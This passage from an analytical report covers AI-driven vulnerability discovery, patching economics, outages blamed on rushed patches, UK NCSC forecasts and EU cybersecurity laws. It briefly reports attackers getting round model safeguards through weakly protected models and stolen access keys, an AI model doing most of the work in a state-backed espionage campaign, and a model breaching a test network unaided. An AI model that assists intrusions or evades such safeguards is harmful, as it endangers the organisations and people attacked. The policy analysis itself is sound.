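zero-days. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, they will usually find different ones, and the attacker keeps about nine. If each side finds 50, the attacker keeps 25. But if each finds 90, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds, and the attacker is back to nine. At 100 there is nothing left.

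Better AI tools work like extra investment by both sides, so in this model they help attackers until each side can find half the flaws, and then help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated bug-finding ambiguous, but they think it would clearly favour defenders in the long term if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers add new ones.

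The economic model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, had argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, which would make defensive searching nearly pointless. The model gives the same result when both sides find very few of the flaws. AI may increase the overlap, because two people who search the same program with the same AI model will probably find many of the same flaws. More overlap helps the defender, since the attacker loses each flaw that both sides find.

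Nobody knows which side of the halfway point today's software is on, but comparing the flaws found in separate searches could give a rough idea. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and four are the same. The first team found 5% of the second team's flaws, so it has probably found about 5% of all the flaws, which would put the total around 2,000. If 40 were the same, the first team would have found about half, and the total would be around 200. Teams that use the same AI model would share more flaws than chance predicts, so the estimate would be too low. Companies that run several models on the same code could still publish such comparisons, which would be more informative than another count of flaws found.

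### Finding a flaw does not install the patch

The best argument for the defenders is that they can search for flaws first. A software maker has the source code and can run an AI model on every new version before customers receive it. The best closed models reach vetted defenders before criminals can download anything similar. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they control the environment. They can add monitoring, change how the system works and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The agency adds that this advantage is not guaranteed and takes investment and discipline.

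Attackers, however, need only one usable flaw, so defenders have to deal with all of them. If a company has 100 serious flaws and a 99% chance of patching each one correctly, it has a 63% chance of missing at least one. This overstates the attacker's position somewhat, because one flaw may lead only to an unimportant computer, and the intruder must then cross the rest of the network unnoticed. But the calculation includes failures in patching, which the zero-day model leaves out. In that model, a flaw stops being useful as soon as the defender finds it, whereas in practice somebody must write a patch and every user must install it.

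The model can be extended to include patch installation. If users have installed the patches for a share *m* of the flaws that defenders found, the attacker is left with *A* × (1 − *mD*/*N*) usable flaws, a mix of zero-days and N-days. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws if users install every patch | If they install 80% | If they install 40% |
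|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 30 | 21 | 23 | 26 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 70 | 21 | 31 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

If users install every patch, the attacker's position starts to worsen once both sides find more than 50 flaws. If they install 80% of patches, it starts to worsen at about 63. If they install fewer than half, better tools on both sides always help the attacker. The same AI model can therefore make a bank safer if it installs most patches, but a town hall less safe if it installs few.

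*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related criticism, that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on companies investing in defence. Leading technology companies are likely to do so, but an organisation that invests nothing will fall behind as soon as attackers invest something. Half of the companies in Moody's data took about three months to patch flaws that attackers were already using, so many organisations are probably behind attackers for at least the first weeks after a flaw is disclosed.

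Patches can make organisations that are slow to install them worse off, because attackers can learn from each one where the flaw was. Defensive searching does more good than harm if attackers would otherwise have found and used the flaw more often than they use the published patch against people who haven't installed it. As AI makes it easier for attackers to find flaws independently, keeping quiet about them becomes less safe, and the case for both searching and automatic updates gets stronger.

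### What AI bug-finding has achieved for defenders

Software makers are fixing far more vulnerabilities than before. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used in most servers and phones, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

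Such totals are weak evidence of how much safer the software has become. The Linux total probably includes fixes for ordinary bugs that no attacker could exploit. A thousand repairs would also be much greater progress if the kernel had 1,500 flaws left than if it had 50,000. The totals do show that finding and repairing flaws can speed up together, at least in large projects with experienced staff.

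The UK government's Project DROMOS, which uses AI to look for security issues in government networks, began as a four-week pilot and then expanded into live systems. Martin reports that it found hundreds of potential issues there, some of them critical. Staff still have to check which ones are real and repair them. The NCSC now plans to extend the search to critical infrastructure and the wider economy through a £70 million centre. A further £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents meant to detect and block attacks. Detection could help organisations that patch slowly more than bug-finding would, since it doesn't depend on knowing about the flaw.

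Software maintainers have to confirm that each reported flaw exists, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. If that took only two hours per flaw, a thousand flaws a month would occupy about 12 full-time people. A company can hire them or use AI for part of the work, but a volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings can't, even though thousands of commercial products may include that program. AI-written reports of imaginary flaws also take up time, because a maintainer often can't tell that they are worthless without investigating.

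So far, defenders seem to have gained more from AI than attackers have. According to Martin, officials say flaws are being discovered faster, though experts have not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year were consistent with this, but Google found a marked increase in exploited flaws between January and August. The gap between discovery and exploitation may reflect a real advantage for defenders, who got the best models first. Or it may last only until attackers can download similar models, in which case exploitation should rise in the first half of 2027.

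### Patches that cause outages

Speed also has drawbacks for defenders. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said there was no indication that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them.

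Several reports nevertheless pointed to AI as an indirect cause. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how banks and the NSA reportedly traced outages to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) describes IT teams rushing out patches, some of which caused system failures. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told reporters that companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption. These reports don't contradict the government's statement, because the outages can be separate accidents even if rushed patching contributed to several of them.

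The Straits Times reports that, according to experts, rushed patches are now a major cause of some outages, partly because they change core systems. The evidence probably doesn't support a broader claim. The explanation is plausible but needs technical evidence for each outage, because an organisation may prefer to blame urgent security work rather than poor testing, and routine updates caused outages long before AI.

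More fixes should lead to more failures. If each fix has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious fault, a month with 60 fixes has a 6% chance of at least one fault, and a month with 1,200 has a 70% chance. The real risk also depends on how a company releases its fixes. Microsoft can put hundreds into one update and test them together, so customers don't have to install 1,200 fixes separately, but if the update fails, they may have to remove all the fixes in it.

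Faster attacks make it harder to justify testing patches before installing them. Suppose five days of testing would lower the chance that a patch causes an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and an outage would cost a company €200,000. Testing then saves €3,000 on average. If the chance that an attacker exploits the unpatched flaw is 0.01% per day and a break-in would cost €2 million, waiting five days costs €1,000 on average, so the company should test. If AI makes the attack ten times as likely, waiting costs €10,000 and the company should install the patch at once, even though it will suffer more outages, which means attackers can impose costs on a company they never attack.

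Companies can avoid part of this choice by installing a patch on a few machines first and, if nothing breaks, on the rest a few hours later. They can also rush patches only for the small share of flaws that attackers are likely to use. Slowing down all patching would be a bad response to the November outages, because it would lower the share of patches that get installed, and the defenders' long-term advantage depends on that share.

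### What the UK expects by 2028

The NCSC publishes the most explicit official forecasts on AI and cyberattacks. Its assessments use a fixed scale of terms, each corresponding to a range of probabilities. The scale runs from "remote chance" through "unlikely", "realistic possibility", "likely" and "highly likely" to "almost certain". A "realistic possibility" ranks below "likely", although many readers would take it as a stronger warning.

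In its annual review of 3 November 2026, the NCSC considered it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028. It also considered it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. The ABC News headline *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) replaces "highly likely" with "will".

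A single attack would fulfil the ransomware forecast, even if it failed or did little damage. The forecast's likelihood also depends on what counts as AI-powered. If malware with AI-written filler code counts, the forecast is very likely to come true.

*Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports a different forecast that Horne gave in June: attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. Much more would have to happen for a campaign across many sectors than for the single ransomware attack in the November forecast, so the change from "likely" to "highly likely" doesn't mean that the NCSC became more worried between the two.

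According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change the goals of attackers in general fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. These correspond closely to speed, volume and cost, three of the four measures of industrialisation. The agency's figures for recent attacks support the judgement that goals are unlikely to change fundamentally. Constantin reports that most successful attacks still used known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials or social engineering, and that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways.

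Horne's most urgent warning, of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, is the hardest to check. "Real prospect" sounds like "realistic possibility" but isn't a term on the scale. The annual review does provide a baseline. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. The number of nationally significant cases is the best one to compare with next year's, because the agency will usually hear about an attack that shuts down a major company, however reliably smaller victims report theirs.

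### How the NCSC's earlier forecasts have fared

The NCSC has published two earlier sets of forecasts. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, looked two years ahead. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. The table compares some of their main judgements with the evidence available by December 2026.

| Forecast | Probability | What happened |
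|---|---|---|
| January 2024: AI makes research on targets and social engineering more effective | Almost certain | Attackers used AI for both, but nobody has measured how many more victims they caught |
| January 2024: more advanced uses appear before 2025 | Unlikely | Correct as far as anyone knows; the best-known cases date from August and November 2025 |
| January 2024: AI gives little or no help with lateral movement | None stated | Probably too low for skilled groups by late 2025 |
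| May 2025: the time from disclosure to exploitation falls further | Almost certain | Mixed; some serious flaws fall within days, but broader data show little change |
| May 2025: skilled criminals offer AI attack tools as a service | Highly likely | Largely correct |
| May 2025: fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish by 2027 | Unlikely | No public case without human direction, but agents now do most of the technical work |

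The NCSC correctly forecast the direction of change and sometimes the details. In May 2025 it expected criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and AI penetration-testing tools. A little over a year later, attackers were using the penetration-testing program ARTEX with models whose safeguards did little to stop them.

The 2024 assessment was less successful at predicting how quickly AI would spread to harder tasks. It predicted that over the next two years AI would give skilled attackers minimal help with moving through a network, and would give novices none. Before the two years were up, Claude had carried out most of the work in a state-backed espionage campaign. The forecast for novices looks better, since the RAND trial that ended in January 2026 found no significant increase in the number of people who completed whole attacks. The assessment did assume no breakthrough in transformative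 AI, and advised readers to keep that assumption under review.

The May 2025 assessment also stated that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. "Near term" and "advanced" are open to interpretation, but this judgement has held up poorly. By 2026, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and a lone hacktivist were also using AI for advanced attacks.

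The forecast about full automation is the most important one to track. In nearly all documented cases, people still choose the targets and set up the systems, which fits the NCSC's view that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. But GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into AISI's hardest simulated network without help in every completed attempt. The ability now exists in a laboratory, at least against an unmonitored network, so the forecast depends on whether attackers obtain AI with this ability and choose to let it run unsupervised.

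Some of the forecasts were so vague that they were almost impossible to prove wrong. In 2024 the NCSC called it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, but it didn't say by how much or compared with what, so even one extra attack would satisfy the wording. The NCSC also wrote that more numerous, complex and damaging operations would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. By that test, the refrigeration attacks would count as evidence for AI, although attackers needed only default passwords and a script to reach that scale.

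Forecasts rated "highly likely" should sometimes be wrong, so one miss or a few hits can't show whether the NCSC's probabilities are accurate. Judging that takes dozens of forecasts with clear outcomes and dates. The NCSC's new *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extends the agency's projections to 2028. They would be easier to check if they included numbers, such as the share of the agency's incident investigations in which it expects to find an AI agent at work.

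## The EU's response, set against the evidence

Most of what the EU is doing about cyberattacks would be worth doing even if no attacker used AI. ENISA's November report recommends five strategic directions for governments, none of them specific to AI in Kitson's summary: enforcing existing laws, handling emergencies better, protecting critical infrastructure, reducing the risks from supply chains and foreign dependencies, and improving citizens' skills.

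Anadolu Ajansı gives more detail on four of these. ENISA wants countries to reduce the burden on organisations that work across borders or fall under several laws. It wants everyone involved in a major cyber crisis to follow the EU's 2025 crisis plan and share information better. It also wants critical sectors to progress at the same pace, and governments to treat dependence on suppliers as more than a technical matter. These aims fit the evidence from 2025 and 2026, when attackers mostly used stolen passwords, known flaws and exposed equipment. But they are very general, so their effect depends on the laws and budgets behind them.

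### What the preparedness score measures

ENISA scores the member states from 0 to 100 on its EU Cybersecurity Index. ENISA's *State of cybersecurity in the EU* calls the index a tool to describe "cybersecurity posture", and EconoTimes says it covers maturity, capabilities and resources. The 2026 average was 71.53, and most countries reached a level that ENISA calls mature or advanced. The average for putting policy into practice at national level was lower, at 66.72.

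The index describes countries, so a government could improve its score by hiring more specialists while a hospital in that country still runs software that nobody has updated for years. The score of 71.53 is not the percentage of attacks that Europe stops.

The threat can also stay "substantial" while the score improves, because attackers can improve at the same time. Suppose better defences cut attackers' success rate by 20%, while cheaper tools lead criminals to make 50% more attempts. Successful attacks would still rise by 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2).

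The average also doesn't show differences between member states. According to Anadolu Ajansı, ENISA found them broadly in line with one another, but Magenta (2026), in *ENISA*, reports that they still differ in how well they prepare for and respond to incidents, the abilities that matter most once an attack has started.

### The sectors that are falling behind

ENISA's NIS360 report, which compares critical sectors rather than countries, gives a more useful picture. It assesses each sector's maturity (how well its organisations manage cyber risk) and criticality (how much society depends on them). *ENISA NIS360 2026* (Paganini, 2026) describes the third edition, in which banking, electricity and telecommunications remain the most mature sectors. Aviation, financial market infrastructures (such as stock exchanges) and trust services (such as providers of electronic signatures) moved into the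 top band.

ENISA places a sector in a "risk zone" if its maturity is below average and lower than its criticality. Digital Watch's *ENISA identifies risk zone sectors in EU cybersecurity assessment* lists health, railways, maritime transport, IT service management, space, public administration, drinking water and wastewater. Rail and the two water sectors entered the zone this year because the average rose, not because they got worse. A longer list therefore doesn't mean that Europe has become less safe, though the list is useful for deciding which sectors to help first.

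Some of the details are more worrying than the rankings. Paganini reports that one in three water organisations surveyed had never done a risk assessment. In public administration, which receives nearly 63% of hacktivist attacks, about half of organisations give their managers no cybersecurity training. The health sector's rating improved partly because drug manufacturers did well, but hospitals still struggle to track their equipment and replace old systems.

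IT service management may be the most important weak spot, because one breached provider can expose all its customers, as in the Swedish ransomware case. Paganini notes that the national authorities supervising this sector are often new to it and short of expertise and staff. Financial supervisors have more experience. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's cybersecurity law for financial companies, also helped market infrastructures move up one band. Supervision probably explains part of the difference, but banks also have larger budgets and lose money directly when criminals get in.

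In the same report, ENISA wrote that AI's benefits had so far been "materialising faster for attackers than defenders". This is a stronger claim than its November statement that AI strengthens both sides, and it is hard to reconcile with what the UK officials reported, since they had seen no rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. The claim is more plausible for the sectors in the risk zone. A large software company can use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks, but a water utility that has never assessed its risks benefits little until it installs those repairs.

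### What the main measures could change

| Measure | Who has to act | From when | What it could change | Useful if attackers don't use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors | National laws were due by 17 October 2024 | The harm from attacks and the share that succeed | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | The skill and cost of an attack, and how much attackers gain from speed | Yes |
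| Cyber Solidarity Act | Mainly governments and ENISA | February 2025 | Harm | Yes |
| Revised Cybersecurity Act | Nobody yet | Proposed on 20 January 2026 | Harm from attacks through suppliers | Yes |
| AI Act, rules for the most capable models | The models' developers | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Skill, cost and volume | No |
| Action plan on cybersecurity and AI | The Commission, ENISA and volunteers | July 2026 to 2027 | How fast defenders repair flaws | Mostly |

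Few of these measures would reduce the number of attempted attacks. None would do much to stop hacktivists from flooding websites with traffic, which accounts for about half of the incidents ENISA recorded. The difficulty of laundering money is one of the main limits on extortion, but these measures leave laundering to other laws and the police.

### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 requires organisations to manage their cyber risks, which includes keeping backups, dealing with vulnerabilities and checking their suppliers' security. Managers must approve these measures and take training. The half of public bodies that don't train their managers may be breaking the law, although some fall outside NIS2 because countries can decide whether to include local authorities. After a significant incident, an organisation has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller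 notification and usually a month for a final report.

Precautions like these reduce the harm but may not deter criminals whose attempts cost almost nothing. A hypothetical criminal who pays €1 per attempt, succeeds once in 500 attempts and makes €3,000 from each success, after collection costs, earns an average profit of €5 per attempt. If NIS2 halved the success rate, that profit would fall to €2, and the criminal would still have a reason to continue.

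The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products rather than the organisations that use them. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to sell products with secure default settings, fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Where practical, products will have to install these updates automatically unless the user opts out.

Automatic updates could be the most important measure on the list, because the defenders' long-term advantage depends on users installing patches. They would help the bakery and the dental practice without either having to hire a specialist. They are harder to use in a hospital or factory, where an unexpected restart can be dangerous.

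The duty to report came first. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and more information within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA through a shared platform.

Because this duty applies only once a flaw is exploited, AI-driven discovery alone won't flood the platform with reports. About 570 new vulnerabilities a day entered the CVE list in November 2026, whereas VulnCheck added fewer than three exploited ones a day to its catalogue in the first half of the year. Several manufacturers may have to report the same flaw if they use the same component, but the number of reports should still be manageable. Early warnings let other users learn about a flaw sooner after the first attack, so they help against zero-days,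 which patching alone can't stop.

The refrigeration attacks show the limits of both laws. If the attackers did use factory passwords, secure default settings would have blocked their easiest way in. But the design rules cover only products put on the market from December 2027 and older ones that the maker substantially changes, so existing freezer controllers could remain exposed for decades. NIS2 covers larger food companies in wholesale and industrial production, which probably includes many supermarket chains, but not the butchers that were also attacked.

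### Help during a large attack

The Cyber Solidarity Act mostly creates shared services. It provides for a network of national and cross-border centres that detect threats, a reserve of private security companies that can help after a serious attack, and reviews of major incidents. The EU budget pays for the reserve, and countries can convert unused emergency help into preventive work. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) encourages countries to use this option for vulnerability scans and automated penetration tests. These services can limit the damage from an attack regardless of who carried it out or what tools they used.

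The reserve does little for victims who learn about a danger too late. In September 2026, the European Court of Auditors criticised the EU's response to major incidents, and *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies information sharing as the main weakness. The refrigeration attacks began weeks later, and the EU bodies' joint statement came only after the second wave. National teams may well have warned shops before that, but many controllers were still reachable. According to Anadolu Ajansı, Lepassaar also named timely information sharing as a lesson of these attacks.

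The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act would replace the law that sets out ENISA's tasks. It also covers security certificates for products and technology supply chain security. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) accompanies the proposal, and a companion directive would simplify NIS2. Anadolu Ajansı still called the revision a proposal in its November account of ENISA's report, so the changes can't yet have affected how anyone defends a network.

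The supply-chain part would let the EU restrict suppliers from countries it considers a security concern, which could reduce the risk of a foreign government using a supplier to get into European networks. It would have done little to protect supermarket freezers, because Danfoss, which made the thousands of controllers Reuters found exposed, is a Danish company.

### What AI developers have to do

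The AI Act is the only one of these laws aimed at the AI models themselves. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the risk that people use the models for cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply, and developers who follow it should generally have outside experts evaluate their models as well.

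The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It says it can demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market.

These powers work best on models run on the developer's own computers. RAND's trial suggests that safeguards can at least slow people down. But the attackers caught using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models with weaker safeguards, and some other attackers used stolen access keys. The AI Act also applies to open-weight models that pose systemic risks, but nobody can withdraw a copy that a criminal has already downloaded. The Act may keep some beginners from getting help with attacks, but it's unlikely to stop an organised gang.

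### The action plan

The Commission presented its action plan on 7 July 2026 after months of pressure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* traces the pressure to April, when Anthropic launched its Mythos model and European governments began to worry whether they would get access to such systems. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that the plan contains nine measures and would come with no new legislation.

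Five of the nine measures were due in the last quarter of 2026: guidelines for access to advanced AI, a secure platform for testing it, a campaign to support open-source software, a competition to develop AI that helps repair flaws, and training for security staff. Work was to start in the third quarter on advice about AI-powered attacks and on better handling of vulnerability reports. The EU's own capacity to evaluate AI models is due in 2027, and the promised computing power for defenders has no date.

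Bertuzzi (2026) wrote for Euronews that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with US companies. The criticism is mostly fair. For example, the plan calls for operators of critical infrastructure to patch faster but sets no deadline, whereas CISA recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. But NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act already contain binding duties, and a new law would probably have taken years to apply.

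The plan focuses on the right problem. The European Commission writes that AI currently finds flaws faster than it helps repair them, which gives attackers an advantage, and that installing the repairs is the harder part. Yet its proposals are strongest on writing patches and weakest on installing them. The competition should produce tools that assist security teams throughout a repair, but for installation, the Commission mainly asks member states to work through existing groups of national authorities.

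The open-source campaign is more concrete. Organisations that depend on a program would voluntarily lend its maintainers skilled staff or AI tools. The Commission cites industry research in which 80% to 89% of codebases in several critical industries contained open-source components with serious vulnerabilities. Many of those flaws may be impossible to exploit in practice, but a volunteer maintainer still has to work out which ones matter. An experienced engineer who supports a widely used project could help thousands of products.

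### Complaints about the rules

A common complaint is that the laws overlap. Suppose criminals exploit a flaw in a software company's product to break into the company's hosting service and copy its customers' personal data. The company may have to report the exploited flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act, the incident under NIS2 and the data theft under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, while its staff are still trying to remove the intruder. ENISA itself recommends making the laws easier to combine, which suggests the problem is real.

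The reports serve different purposes, since other users need to know about the flaw and customers need to know about their data. That justifies collecting the information, but not making a company enter it three times. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal for several kinds of incident report, which would still collect the information but spare companies much of the work.

Countries have also been slow to adopt NIS2. Because it is a directive, each country has to turn it into national law. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so. In July 2026 it was still telling governments to adopt and apply the rules "as a matter of urgency". The delay matters most for companies that work in several countries and attacks that cross borders. Even so, NIS360 found that organisations were already using the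 new legislation to get money for security. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids this delay because it is a regulation and applies directly, although national authorities still have to enforce it.

NIS2 leaves out most companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover. This spares them paperwork, but it also means nobody checks their security. These companies are the most likely to become profitable targets as AI makes attacks cheaper. Extending NIS2 to all of them would be expensive, and the authorities can't yet supervise the organisations already covered.

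It makes more sense to protect small firms through the products and services they buy, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. The Act covers manufacturers of every size, so small ones bear some of the cost. It eases this burden slightly by exempting micro and small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. A three-person company may still struggle to support its product for five years, but if it can't repair its software, its customers are in danger regardless of its size.

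### Whether Europe can use the best models for defence

The European Commission can request access to a frontier model to check whether its developer complies with the AI Act, but no EU law entitles a hospital, a national response team or ENISA to use the same model to look for flaws in its own systems. The developer decides who can join its programme for vetted defenders, and the Commission complains that the selection criteria are often unclear.

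The access guidelines, which the Commission calls a Blueprint, should set out which European organisations qualify and how developers can give them access without also letting in criminals. They won't oblige any developer to take part. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* page, last updated on 24 November 2026, still says the Commission "will" develop the Blueprint with ENISA.

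The testing platform doesn't solve the access problem either, because participants have to bring their own access keys and pay their own costs. It can still save work, since a hospital could test a model on a simulated network before giving it access to real patient systems. Most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU, and the EU won't have its own evaluation capacity before 2027. By spring 2027, criminals may be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

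Access can also end suddenly. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, six days before the Commission presented its plan. The Blueprint is supposed to include steps for such a case. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly with member states, which may lower the price but can't stop a foreign government from blocking access.

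Building comparable models in Europe would remove this dependence, but the Commission estimates that it would take hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. The EU is putting about €200 million into AI for cybersecurity and the security of AI under its current long-term budget. The difference shows how unlikely Europe is to have a competitive frontier model soon, although that money was never meant to pay for one.

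This matters less for most defenders than the debate suggests. The Commission recommends that organisations start with models they can already use, including open-source ones. An open-weight model can run on a computer in Europe, and no company or government can switch it off. Judging by GLM-5.3's results in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, such models should also be able to find many of the flaws in ordinary business software. Running a Chinese model on sensitive systems carries risks, so it is worth testing it in isolation first. An organisation that takes three months to install a patch would gain more from installing it within a week than from using a model six months newer.
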